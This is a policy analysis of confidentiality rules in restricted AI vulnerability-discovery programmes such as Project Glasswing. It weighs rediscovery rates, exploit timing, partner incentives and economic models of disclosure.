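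The duplicates show that Anthropic sometimes records the same bug twice when it repeatedly searches the same projects with its own models. An attacker would probably use a different model, with other instructions, on other software. Anthropic's rate of duplicates could be high while attackers rarely rediscover the same bugs, or the reverse. Maintainers could provide better evidence by recording how often unconnected teams report the same flaw, which models the teams used and how many days separated the reports.

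### How long silence can protect an unpatched flaw

Attackers can look for flaws without a restricted model. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit.

The best freely downloadable models are also only months behind restricted ones. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 four months after Mythos Preview reached partners. Lbath and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Confidentiality may therefore keep a flaw from attackers for a few months if only the newest model can find it, but perhaps for only days if the flaw is easy to find.

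Partners cannot easily tell whether attackers could find the same flaw themselves. Earlier frontier models had missed the hospital software flaw that Google's Gemini 4 Argon found in 2026, which suggests that attackers with older models would struggle to find it too. But small models repeatedly found many of the web application flaws in HoF-Bench, which suggests that attackers could find those without a frontier model.

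Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with AI as already public. Bagnall countered that AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from an announcement, so it matters more than before that everyone patches at the same time. Both points favour a short embargo. If others may find the flaw next week, a long silence leaves users unknowingly exposed, but publishing full details before a patch exists would help even unskilled attackers. A private warning that leaves out the exploit could leak, but the case for sending one gets stronger the longer the repair takes.

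### What attackers learn from a patch

A patch shows which code the maintainer changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. Even if a company publishes only the finished program, attackers can compare the old version with the new one. This used to take an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do it.

In demonstrations, AI has made developing attacks from public information much faster. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser software within hours. GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each release came out.

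The most detailed test is *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), which studied Android phones. Android is built on Linux, and a public fix to Linux can take months to reach phones. The researchers used publicly available AI models to sort through 33 months of these fixes and picked 152 candidates. AI agents reproduced 38 of the flaws these fixed on Android and produced working exploits for 17. The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. On real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

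Fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to the Pixel phones. The median covers only eight pairings of a flaw with a phone and excludes flaws still unpatched when the study ended, so the typical delay may be longer. The $321 excludes failed attempts, so it understates what an attacker would spend. But even at several times that price, an attacker would have months to use the result.

Many organisations are slow to install available patches. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* estimates that most large companies need about five months to halve their open exposure. More attackers can begin exploiting a flaw in that time. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited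 a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

The case for silence is much weaker once a patch is out. Attackers can already read the patch, while a small hospital may not realise that it is more urgent than the dozens of other updates waiting. The best remaining argument for silence is that a warning shows attackers which patches deserve their attention. Official notices often don't do this. Only 3 of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, yet the agents picked out those flaws from public fixes without such help. A warning could spare a hospital months of exposure, while it might save an attacker only some hours of sorting. Sharing a working exploit would help an attacker more, because it would remove the hardest part of the job. Most of the candidate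 flaws in the study never yielded one.

### Whether attacks now come sooner

If AI can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, real attacks should be arriving sooner, but the published figures disagree about whether they are. Google's long-running series, which Kutscher updates, shows a sharp fall in the average time to exploitation, as does the Zero Day Clock, an online tracker whose data *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces. The figures are flatter in the review by Lbath and colleagues and in Garrity's two VulnCheck reports, *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026).

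| Source | Measure | Earlier figures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Kutscher and Help Net Security | Average days from patch to first attack | 63 in 2018; −1 in 2024 | −7 in 2025 (estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock, in *Certifying Ghosts* | Median days from disclosure to first exploit | 771 in 2018 | 0 in 2025–2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median days from CVE record to the US government's list of exploited flaws, if listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 in each year from 2022 | 2 to 5 in 2026 |
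| Garrity | Median days from CVE record to VulnCheck's list, for all newly listed flaws | 120 in 2025 | 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Garrity, updated in Garrity | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 23.6% in 2024; 29% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |

Google's average is negative because it includes flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, so it does not mean that attackers now need less than a day to study a patch. Those attackers cannot have learned of the flaw from the patch, so the figure is also evidence that many attacks start without public disclosure. AI cannot explain most of the fall, because the average was already down to five days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

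The evidence from the Zero Day Clock is weaker. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the project leaves important terms undefined and that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws in 2018, when its data series begins. Exploitation may also look faster in recent years than it really is, because flaws disclosed in 2026 that take years to be exploited are not yet in the data. *Certifying Ghosts* treats the fall in time to exploitation as real but accepts that the data do not prove AI caused it.

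Lbath and colleagues track every flaw for the same 90 days, so slow cases don't distort the comparison, and they find no trend. Public exploit code did not appear sooner either. The median was 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. VulnCheck's median is much longer because its list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. That median fell by a third, but the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200. The number of attacks can still rise without a change in their timing. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

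All these figures depend on poor records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7 per cent. For about two-thirds, the earliest date of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. A fall in the time to attack from five days to one could easily go undetected in such data. The flat figures rule out a collapse in the typical time to attack, but attackers may be using AI in ways the catalogues do not record.

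Glasswing provides a test of whether more disclosure leads to more attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 companies and organisations that had early access to Mythos with Chinese firms that could not get it and with 26 large firms from other countries. The Glasswing group's disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms. Yet the number of the group's flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed about the same, at roughly 6.5 a month. Public exploit code for the group's flaws increased by about two-thirds, in line with disclosures, so attackers had more material available but apparently did not use it.

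Because attacks on any one firm's flaws are rare, Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise. The study covers published flaws in the firms' own products, and private warnings about unpatched flaws in other people's software could have different effects. VulnCheck's data are consistent with Mosk's. By mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, which Garrity says is about the rate for all flaws.

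### Lessons that do not identify a flaw

Some of what partners learn would not help an attacker find any particular flaw. Partners might report that the model raises too many false alarms in C code, or that their own staff took weeks to install patches. Much of the best defensive advice is already public. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 ways of coping with AI-driven vulnerability discovery and found the strongest support for writing software in languages that prevent common memory errors. Such errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. Automatic updates also had moderate support. An attacker gains almost nothing from this advice, so a clause that stopped partners from repeating it would have no security benefit.

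Search methods, which stay useful to attackers after any patch, are harder to judge. The way a search is organised can matter as much as the model. In HoF-Bench, twelve searches divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four searches with the best single model found 65 for $128. Simecek and colleagues published that result, and AISLE had already publicly released a simple scanner of the same kind. Keeping a partner's search method confidential would protect people only if the method worked much better than the tools attackers can already download.

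## What do partners, developers and the public gain or lose from confidentiality?

Partners and developers want confidentiality for reasons besides keeping flaws from attackers. Partners want to protect their own systems, reputations and profits. A confidentiality clause could meet most of those needs by barring the developer and the other partners from discussing each partner's own systems, while leaving everyone free to warn about shared software. Developers gain control over how the public hears about their models, which makes the developers' claims harder to check.

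### What partners want to protect

When the large hospital joins a programme, it runs the model over its own code and network, and the results amount to a list of its weaknesses. It will want to know who else can see that list before it searches thoroughly. Anthropic says Glasswing's partners asked for assurances about this at the outset, and Quartz reports that they were wary of publicity about taking part. The worry is reasonable, because such a list would make the hospital a more attractive target.

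But a ban on outside sharing does not seem necessary to attract partners. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, two weeks after the looser terms became public. This does not show how candid the new partners are, and they may have wanted access badly enough to accept terms they disliked. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* described European banks as afraid of missing out on Mythos, while OpenAI and the French company Mistral offered them alternatives. A better test would compare how much partners told Anthropic and each other before and after May, but nobody appears to have published such figures.

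Partners can also share lessons without being named. In its May update, Anthropic described how Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic did not name the bank, but other banks can watch for the same methods.

A narrow clause could protect partners without preventing warnings. It would forbid the developer and the other partners to reveal a partner's private code, the layout of its network, the flaws in its own systems or, if the partner wished, its membership of the programme. The partner could still disclose any of these. The clause would not cover flaws in software that other organisations also run, which would go through the usual coordinated disclosure. The large hospital could then warn the small one about the imaging software without mentioning that its own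 machines were exposed.

A confidentiality clause would need careful wording where a partner also sells software. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, and many organisations run Windows. If the clause protected everything about a partner's products, another partner that found a flaw in Windows could not warn anyone without Microsoft's consent. The clause should therefore cover only what a partner reveals through the programme, not what others discover about its products for themselves.

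Legal liability is harder to deal with by contract. Once the model reports a flaw in the hospital's systems, the hospital has a written record that it knew about the flaw. If thieves later use the flaw to steal patient data, the patients' lawyers will ask for that record. A confidentiality clause gives little protection, because such clauses commonly allow disclosures required by law, as OpenAI's does.

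Another risk of sending a warning is that the model may be wrong. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers for flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the comparison against the ledger. A hospital that passed on the model's rating unchecked could alarm its neighbours unnecessarily and face a complaint from the software's supplier. It can reduce that risk by checking the finding and saying how sure it is.

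Listed companies also worry about news that could move their share price. On 27 March 2026, shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5 per cent, and shares in Okta and Zscaler fell 6 per cent, after reports that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Investors were reacting to news about a model, not to a flaw in any company's product, so the episode is weak evidence of how a leaked finding would affect share prices. Still, a company could reasonably want to patch its product before investors hear about a flaw. The narrow clause would allow that, since nobody else in the programme could reveal what the company had found in its own code.

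Security companies have a commercial reason to favour secrecy. A partner such as CrowdStrike can learn which methods work months before competitors that lack access, and build them into the products it sells. ABI Research, a market research firm, argues that limiting access to the largest companies entrenches their advantages. This is an analyst's opinion unsupported by measurements, but the incentive is clear. Anthropic's May change doesn't remove that incentive, because it allows partners to share their methods but doesn't require them to. A vendor has a fair claim to methods it developed at its own expense, but a much weaker claim to stay silent about a flaw in somebody else's software, because the people who run that software bear the risk.

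### The developer as a bottleneck

Confidentiality benefits a developer if it persuades cautious organisations to join. It can also keep details of an unreleased model from competitors, though not for long. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Details can also leak from sources other than partners, as in March, when news about Mythos came from an unsecured data cache. A clause covering what the developer tells partners in confidence would protect details of the model without restricting warnings about software.

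Under Glasswing's launch terms, partners may have had to pass their findings through Anthropic. Anthropic's published figures cover only its own scans of open-source software, but they show how slow a central process can be. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through this route. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because capacity is limited, and it calls human review "the rate limiting step".

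Waiting to report flaws is risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases ended well, but an attacker could have found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

Anthropic has responded by skipping the outside review where maintainers agree. Maintainers who use its October scanning service sort the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Someone still has to check those reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.

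The outside firms, by contrast, judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real. Their figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so their test was looser than the one a maintainer uses to decide what deserves attention. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and maintainers of a less examined project might find more of the reports useful.

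Letting partners contact maintainers directly means reports don't have to go through the developer, but it does not produce patches any faster. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed time to write fixes. Jacob Warner of the security company Xcape predicted in Security Boulevard that the looser terms would bring more complex AI-generated reports than human teams could sort. Luta Security, a consultancy that works on vulnerability handling, argues that the real bottlenecks are writing and installing patches. Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem, but Anthropic's figures support their opinions. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. While users wait for patches, a partner that is free to speak can at least tell them which feature to switch off.

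### Checking what the developer claims

Anthropic chooses which results about its models to publish, and it has a commercial interest in impressive ones. It sells Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. The Decoder points out that the company is in effect selling protection against a threat it publicises. Flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The briefing's main criticism is that outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's results.

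The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. He compared the published examples to a highlight reel, because outsiders did not know how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The ledger ratings that Garrity later compared were much less favourable, and he could compare them only because Anthropic had published them.

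The missing evidence weakens the critics' case too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that nobody could say so without the data Anthropic was withholding.

Public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploit development. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the benchmarks test how well a model develops exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

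Epoch AI could not establish a similar leap in finding flaws. No public benchmark for that skill was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so it counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had published. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But partners may have found more flaws because they searched more, as Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

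Partners have figures that could be used to tell these explanations apart. If several of them published what they had spent, and what an older model found in the same code on the same budget, outsiders could work out how much the new model added. Neither figure would help an attacker, so confidentiality about the model itself is hard to justify on security grounds here. However, Anthropic's May permissions do not expressly cover such observations.

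Limited access also meant that people debating Mythos Preview were talking about different versions of it. Some outside testers had used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. Epoch AI could download the other models' full test results on ExploitBench, a benchmark whose development Anthropic supported, but had only average scores for the partners' version of Mythos.

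Some partners published accounts that helped fill the gaps. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it sells security products and benefits when customers believe the threat has grown. Stenberg, who has no such product to sell, saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the tools that had already searched curl. A broad confidentiality clause would keep both favourable and unfavourable accounts from outsiders, who would see only what the developer chose to release.

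Anthropic's published hashes let outsiders check some secret findings later. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a report's full details, including the flaw's location, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. A match with the report that Anthropic later releases does not prove that the flaw is serious. It also does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records. The ledger of hashes covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates, so outsiders have no hashes to check for the rest.

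Partial records can also mislead careful readers. VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, a figure Poireault reported, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date. One likely reason for the gap is that the ledger omits details until the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after a patch appears. Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether the gap reflects a reporting delay or a mistake.

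Public bodies can check a model without publishing anything dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests by British government researchers, who found a significant improvement on simulated multistep attacks. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US government test their unreleased models, according to CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). Such tests are good evidence of what a model can do under controlled conditions, but weaker evidence of how many false alarms a hospital's staff would have to sort through. Partners are better placed to report that.

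### Who should set the terms

Jessica Ji is a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she welcomed Glasswing's expansion but asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "in charge of these kinds of partnerships". She worried that AI companies could disrupt existing partnerships between government and industry if they set the terms and chose the members, and she doubted how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit. These are her opinions, and she has no evident commercial stake in the matter.

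The history of Glasswing's contracts makes her question reasonable. Anthropic set the confidentiality terms, loosened them five weeks later and can presumably tighten them in future agreements. Partners had some influence over the terms, if Anthropic's account is right. The small hospital had none, although it depends on what the large one is allowed to tell it. Anthropic promised in May to work with the US and allied governments on adding partners, but no public body appears to approve the terms.

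Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes turning the project into an industry body with its own board and funding. The essay's author advises technology companies and helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions about what users may post. The essay calls for binding commitments and notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that publicly adopt a code and then break it. It does not discuss confidentiality clauses, but such a body could write one rule for all the programmes, so that the large hospital's freedom to warn others would no longer depend on which company's model had found the flaw.

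An industry body could also protect its founders from competition. The essay warns that a badly designed one could become a cartel, with competitors having to ask the established companies for permission to operate. OpenAI has criticised "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", which the essay takes as aimed at Glasswing. However, OpenAI is a competitor and also decides who may use its own most capable cyber models.

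In Security Boulevard, Lydia Zhang, whose company Ridge Security sells security-testing products, raised two objections to the May change. One was that letting partners share at their own discretion creates a grey area, because no law, regulation or industry convention governs how they should use that discretion. Her view is largely right about warnings to other users, on which the norms of coordinated disclosure give little guidance. Small organisations would know better what to expect if the programme specified when a partner should warn them.

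She also objected that competition from OpenAI's Daybreak explained the change better than any wish to spread warnings. OpenAI had announced Daybreak earlier that month, which fits her explanation but does not prove it. Digital Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic was responding to concern that the limits could harm small and medium-sized companies. Regulators and Congress were also pressing Anthropic, so it may well have had several reasons. The motive matters mainly because it may affect how long the permissions last. If Anthropic loosened the terms to keep up with a competitor, it may have less reason to offer the same freedom in future contracts once that competition eases.

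## When does telling more defenders reduce total harm?

Telling more defenders about an unpatched flaw reduces total harm if attackers would probably have found it anyway and most of those defenders can act on the warning. If attackers are unlikely to find the flaw, or few defenders can do anything before a patch exists, extra warnings mainly increase the chance of a leak. A small model shows when the benefit of warning more defenders outweighs the risk of a leak. Economists have studied parts of this problem since the early 2000s, but they assumed that flaws were scarce.

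### A model of one flaw

Suppose N organisations run the hospital imaging software from the earlier example, and the maintainer will release a patch after T days. A partner warns k of the organisations. A share m of those can protect themselves at once, perhaps by switching off a feature. Attackers can rediscover the flaw, at a rate of r per day, or learn of it from a leak, at a rate of c per day for each organisation that has the warning. If attackers learn of the flaw before the patch arrives, each unprotected organisation suffers harm with probability q. The expected number of harmed organisations is:

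(1 − exp(−(r + ck)T)) × q × (N − mk)

Each extra warning raises the first part, which is the chance that attackers learn of the flaw within T days. It also lowers the last part, which is the number of organisations that remain exposed.

Suppose 1,000 organisations share a flaw that will take 60 days to patch. Each warned organisation has a 0.001 per cent chance per day of leaking the flaw to attackers (c = 0.00001), and 80 per cent of warned organisations protect themselves (m = 0.8). If attackers learn of the flaw, they harm 10 per cent of the organisations still exposed (q = 0.1). If attackers also have a 0.2 per cent chance per day of finding the flaw by themselves (r = 0.002), they have about an 11 per cent chance of doing so before the patch. Warning 500 organisations instead of 50 then raises the expected number harmed from about 13 to 21. The number exposed falls from 960 to 600, but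 the chance that attackers learn of the flaw rises from 14 to 34 per cent.

If r is 0.02, attackers have a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw on their own. Leaks therefore add little to the risk, so warning 500 organisations instead of 50 lowers expected harm from about 68 to 47. But if only a fifth of the recipients can protect themselves, expected harm is about 70 whether 50 or 500 are warned.

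The table gives expected harm for these cases and a few others.

| Rediscovery rate r, per day | Share m able to act | None warned | 50 warned | 500 warned | All 1,000 warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 9 |
| 0.002 | 0.8 | 11 | 13 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 70 | 68 | 47 | 17 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 11 | 14 | 31 | 41 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 67 |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real software, but the top row corresponds to a rediscovery rate of about 17 per cent a year, which is within the range the Harvard researchers estimated in 2017. At that rate, silence causes the least harm. When m is 0.8, sending 500 warnings instead of 50 reduces total harm once attackers have more than about a 26 per cent chance of finding the flaw during the 60 days. When m is 0.2, that threshold rises to about 69 per cent.

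In the second row, the worst choice is to warn about 450 organisations. Every recipient adds the same risk of a leak, but a leak does less damage once most organisations have protected themselves. The best policy in this model is therefore always to warn nobody or everybody. That result depends on treating all organisations alike. A real partner could first warn those with the most to lose and the best record of keeping secrets, so warning a small group would work better than the table indicates.

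The last column is probably too optimistic, because a warning sent to all 1,000 organisations is almost public. If attackers learned of the flaw immediately but 80 per cent of organisations still protected themselves in time, expected harm would be 20, which is far lower than under silence when r is 0.02 but higher when r is 0.002. If only 20 per cent could protect themselves in time, expected harm would be 80, which is higher than under silence in every row.

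The leak rate is also low, giving each recipient a 0.06 per cent chance of leaking over the 60 days, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier illustration of leaks. With a 1 per cent chance, going from 50 warnings to 500 still raises harm at the lower of the two main rediscovery rates, from about 44 to 60, and still reduces it at the higher one, from about 78 to 60. But if m is 0.2, the extra warnings now increase harm even at the higher rediscovery rate, from about 81 to 90.

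The model assumes that organisations act on a warning the day they get it, although some need weeks. It counts the same harm whether attackers learn of the flaw on day 2 or day 59. It leaves out attacks after the patch comes out and the disruption caused by protective measures, such as delayed scans at a hospital that switches off its viewer. Attackers with fewer targets might attack the remaining ones harder, which would raise q. The model also treats the patch date as fixed, but the number of people who know about a flaw can affect how quickly the maintainer repairs it.

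### Closed groups and public warnings

In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began paying people who found software flaws and passing the details to subscribers. Under the older system, volunteers reported flaws to CERT, a publicly funded centre that handled the reports through coordinated disclosure, which ended in a free public advisory. Kannan and Telang (2005) compared the two systems mathematically in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*.

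They assumed a single flaw, one well-meaning finder, one hacker and one company with a monopoly on selling warnings. The finder and the hacker each have some chance of discovering the flaw without trying, and each can raise that chance by searching for it. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack, and they subscribe if the expected loss they avoid exceeds the fee.

The company makes the most profit by charging a fee that only a third of users will pay. Those users have the most to lose, so the excluded two-thirds account for only about 30 per cent of the potential losses. This is an argument for closed groups, because a programme that admits the largest targets first can protect against most of the potential losses with few members. However, the small hospital is among the excluded, and its losses count for little in this calculation because they are small in money terms.

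Kannan and Telang consider a company that leaks flaws once its subscribers are safe. The leaks expose everyone else, which makes a subscription more valuable and lets the company raise its fee. They find that users are then almost always worse off than under CERT, even if volunteers never report anything to CERT. There is no evidence that AI developers leak flaws to attract members, and a developer that charges for use of its model has less to gain from doing so.

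A company that doesn't leak can do better than CERT, but only when volunteers seldom find the flaw. Its payments encourage the finder to search harder, and the hacker makes less effort because the finder is more likely to find the flaw first. Once volunteers are likely enough to find the flaw without being paid, the payments achieve little and CERT's free advisory is better because it reaches everyone. Kannan and Telang found that a public body that pays finders and warns all users for free does better than both, unless volunteers find flaws so readily that paying them is pointless.

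AI lets people find flaws with less effort, which favours open warnings over closed groups in this model. But it helps the hacker as well as the finder, so losses rise under every system. The model also assumes that everyone warned in time is safe, which is equivalent to setting m at 1. The section's own model suggests that much depends on that assumption.

Kannan and Telang assumed that subscribers would not pass warnings on. They argued that sharing would make little difference anyway, because the company would sell fewer subscriptions at a proportionately higher price and the same users would go without. This argument does not apply well to Glasswing. Anthropic charges for use of the model, so it has no price per warning to raise when a large hospital warns a small one. Warnings that partners are allowed to share can therefore reach organisations that a subscription service would exclude.

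### How long to keep a flaw private

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long an embargo should last. In its model, a public planner decides how long to protect the vendor from disclosure, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The planner wants to minimise the total cost to society, while the vendor cares about its own costs. Kannan and Telang cite an earlier model by Arora and other colleagues in which a profit-seeking vendor is less willing to patch than would be best for society.

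According to the summary in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, because it gives the vendor time to write a patch but discourages delay. In the section's model, with r at 0.02 and 50 organisations warned, cutting the wait for a patch from 60 days to 30 lowers expected harm from about 68 to 44. Warning ten times as many organisations instead reduces harm by slightly less.

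A deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if someone is free to publish when it passes. If a confidentiality clause bars a partner from ever publishing a finding, the vendor can ignore that partner's deadline, unless the AI developer enforces one instead. A clause that expires with the embargo would avoid this problem.

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, as the earlier evidence on rediscovery and Android patches showed.

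Deadlines also assume that a vendor could go faster if it wanted to, which may be true of a large software company. But a volunteer maintainer who receives fifty valid reports in a month cannot write fifty patches just because a deadline is approaching, and enforcing the deadline would publish flaws that have no fix. When AI produces the reports, the best deadline may depend on how many other reports the maintainer is already handling, which a model of a single flaw leaves out.

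Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor whose updates reveal the flaws they repair. Users decide whether an update is worth installing, and a hacker decides whether to search for unknown flaws. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy for the hacker. Otherwise, the update reveals a flaw that would have been too hard to find. Landolt and colleagues add that, in Canann's model, enough users must also install the update. These conditions resemble a high r and a high m. AI makes the first condition more likely to hold by making searches easier, but a large number of updates could make the second less likely.

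Landolt and colleagues concluded that a developer can now help defenders mainly through the timing of access to the model itself. In their game, a developer decides when to release a model, and then a defender races to fix several flaws before an attacker exploits them. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Giving the defender the new model first helps, but giving it to both sides at once does not and can make matters worse.

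This is a good argument for restricted access, though the success rates in the game come from a panel of language models standing in for human experts. It is a much weaker argument for confidentiality, because the game has only one defender and so nobody outside the programme to warn. A developer could give partners the model early, as the game's results suggest, and still let them share what they find.

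### Whether partners would choose to share

Removing a confidentiality clause helps only if partners pass on their findings. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms in a sharing body such as an ISAC. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and a fraction of its spending also protects the other.

Sharing information saves firms money but does not necessarily improve their security. Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 on its own, and sharing lets half of what each spends benefit the other. In the simplest version of the model, each firm then spends about 6.7 and is as secure as before, because half of the other's 6.7 makes up the difference. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per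 cent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses.

When two firms can each decide how much to share, each does best by sharing nothing, even though both would gain from an enforced agreement to share. If one firm shares more, the other spends less on its own security and has less to offer in return. This prediction fits a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it told an ISAC.

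Gordon and colleagues proposed that a sharing body charge each member for the other members' losses and refund what those losses would average if everyone shared fully. A firm that withheld useful information would pay for the consequences. The scheme would be hard to run because the sharing body would need to know each member's potential losses and how spending changed that member's risks.

This free-riding is plausible between two Glasswing partners because both may rely on the same open-source program, and each may leave the other to search it. The two hospitals differ because the small one has no restricted model. The large hospital therefore expects no findings in return and loses nothing if the small one relaxes. But it also gains little by sending a warning, which takes staff time to check and write.

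Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two firms with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Shared information may leak and frighten customers away, but customers may also trust firms that cooperate on security and buy more from them.

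If the gain in trust is large enough, sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and invest more. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because the extra demand softens price competition between them. Larger firms also share more, since they spread the benefit over more sales. Firms left to themselves share less than would maximise their combined profits, and fall even further short of what would be best for society, because they ignore much of the benefit to competitors and customers. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favoured coordination between firms, provided the firms did not also coordinate prices.

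In this model, firms share nothing unless customers notice and reward cooperation. Customers of a security company may well notice, which could help explain why some Glasswing partners publicised their results. But patients are unlikely to choose a hospital because it warned a neighbouring hospital about an imaging flaw. The firms with a commercial reason to share may therefore not be those whose warnings would prevent the most harm.

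### Thousands of flaws at once

Both sharing models assume that more information is more useful, with no limit on how much a recipient can absorb. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead models an organisation as a network of connected systems with a limited capacity for repairs. In this model, when flaws that need action arrive faster than staff can deal with them, a backlog builds up, staff get worse at picking out the urgent cases, and the delay gives attackers more time.

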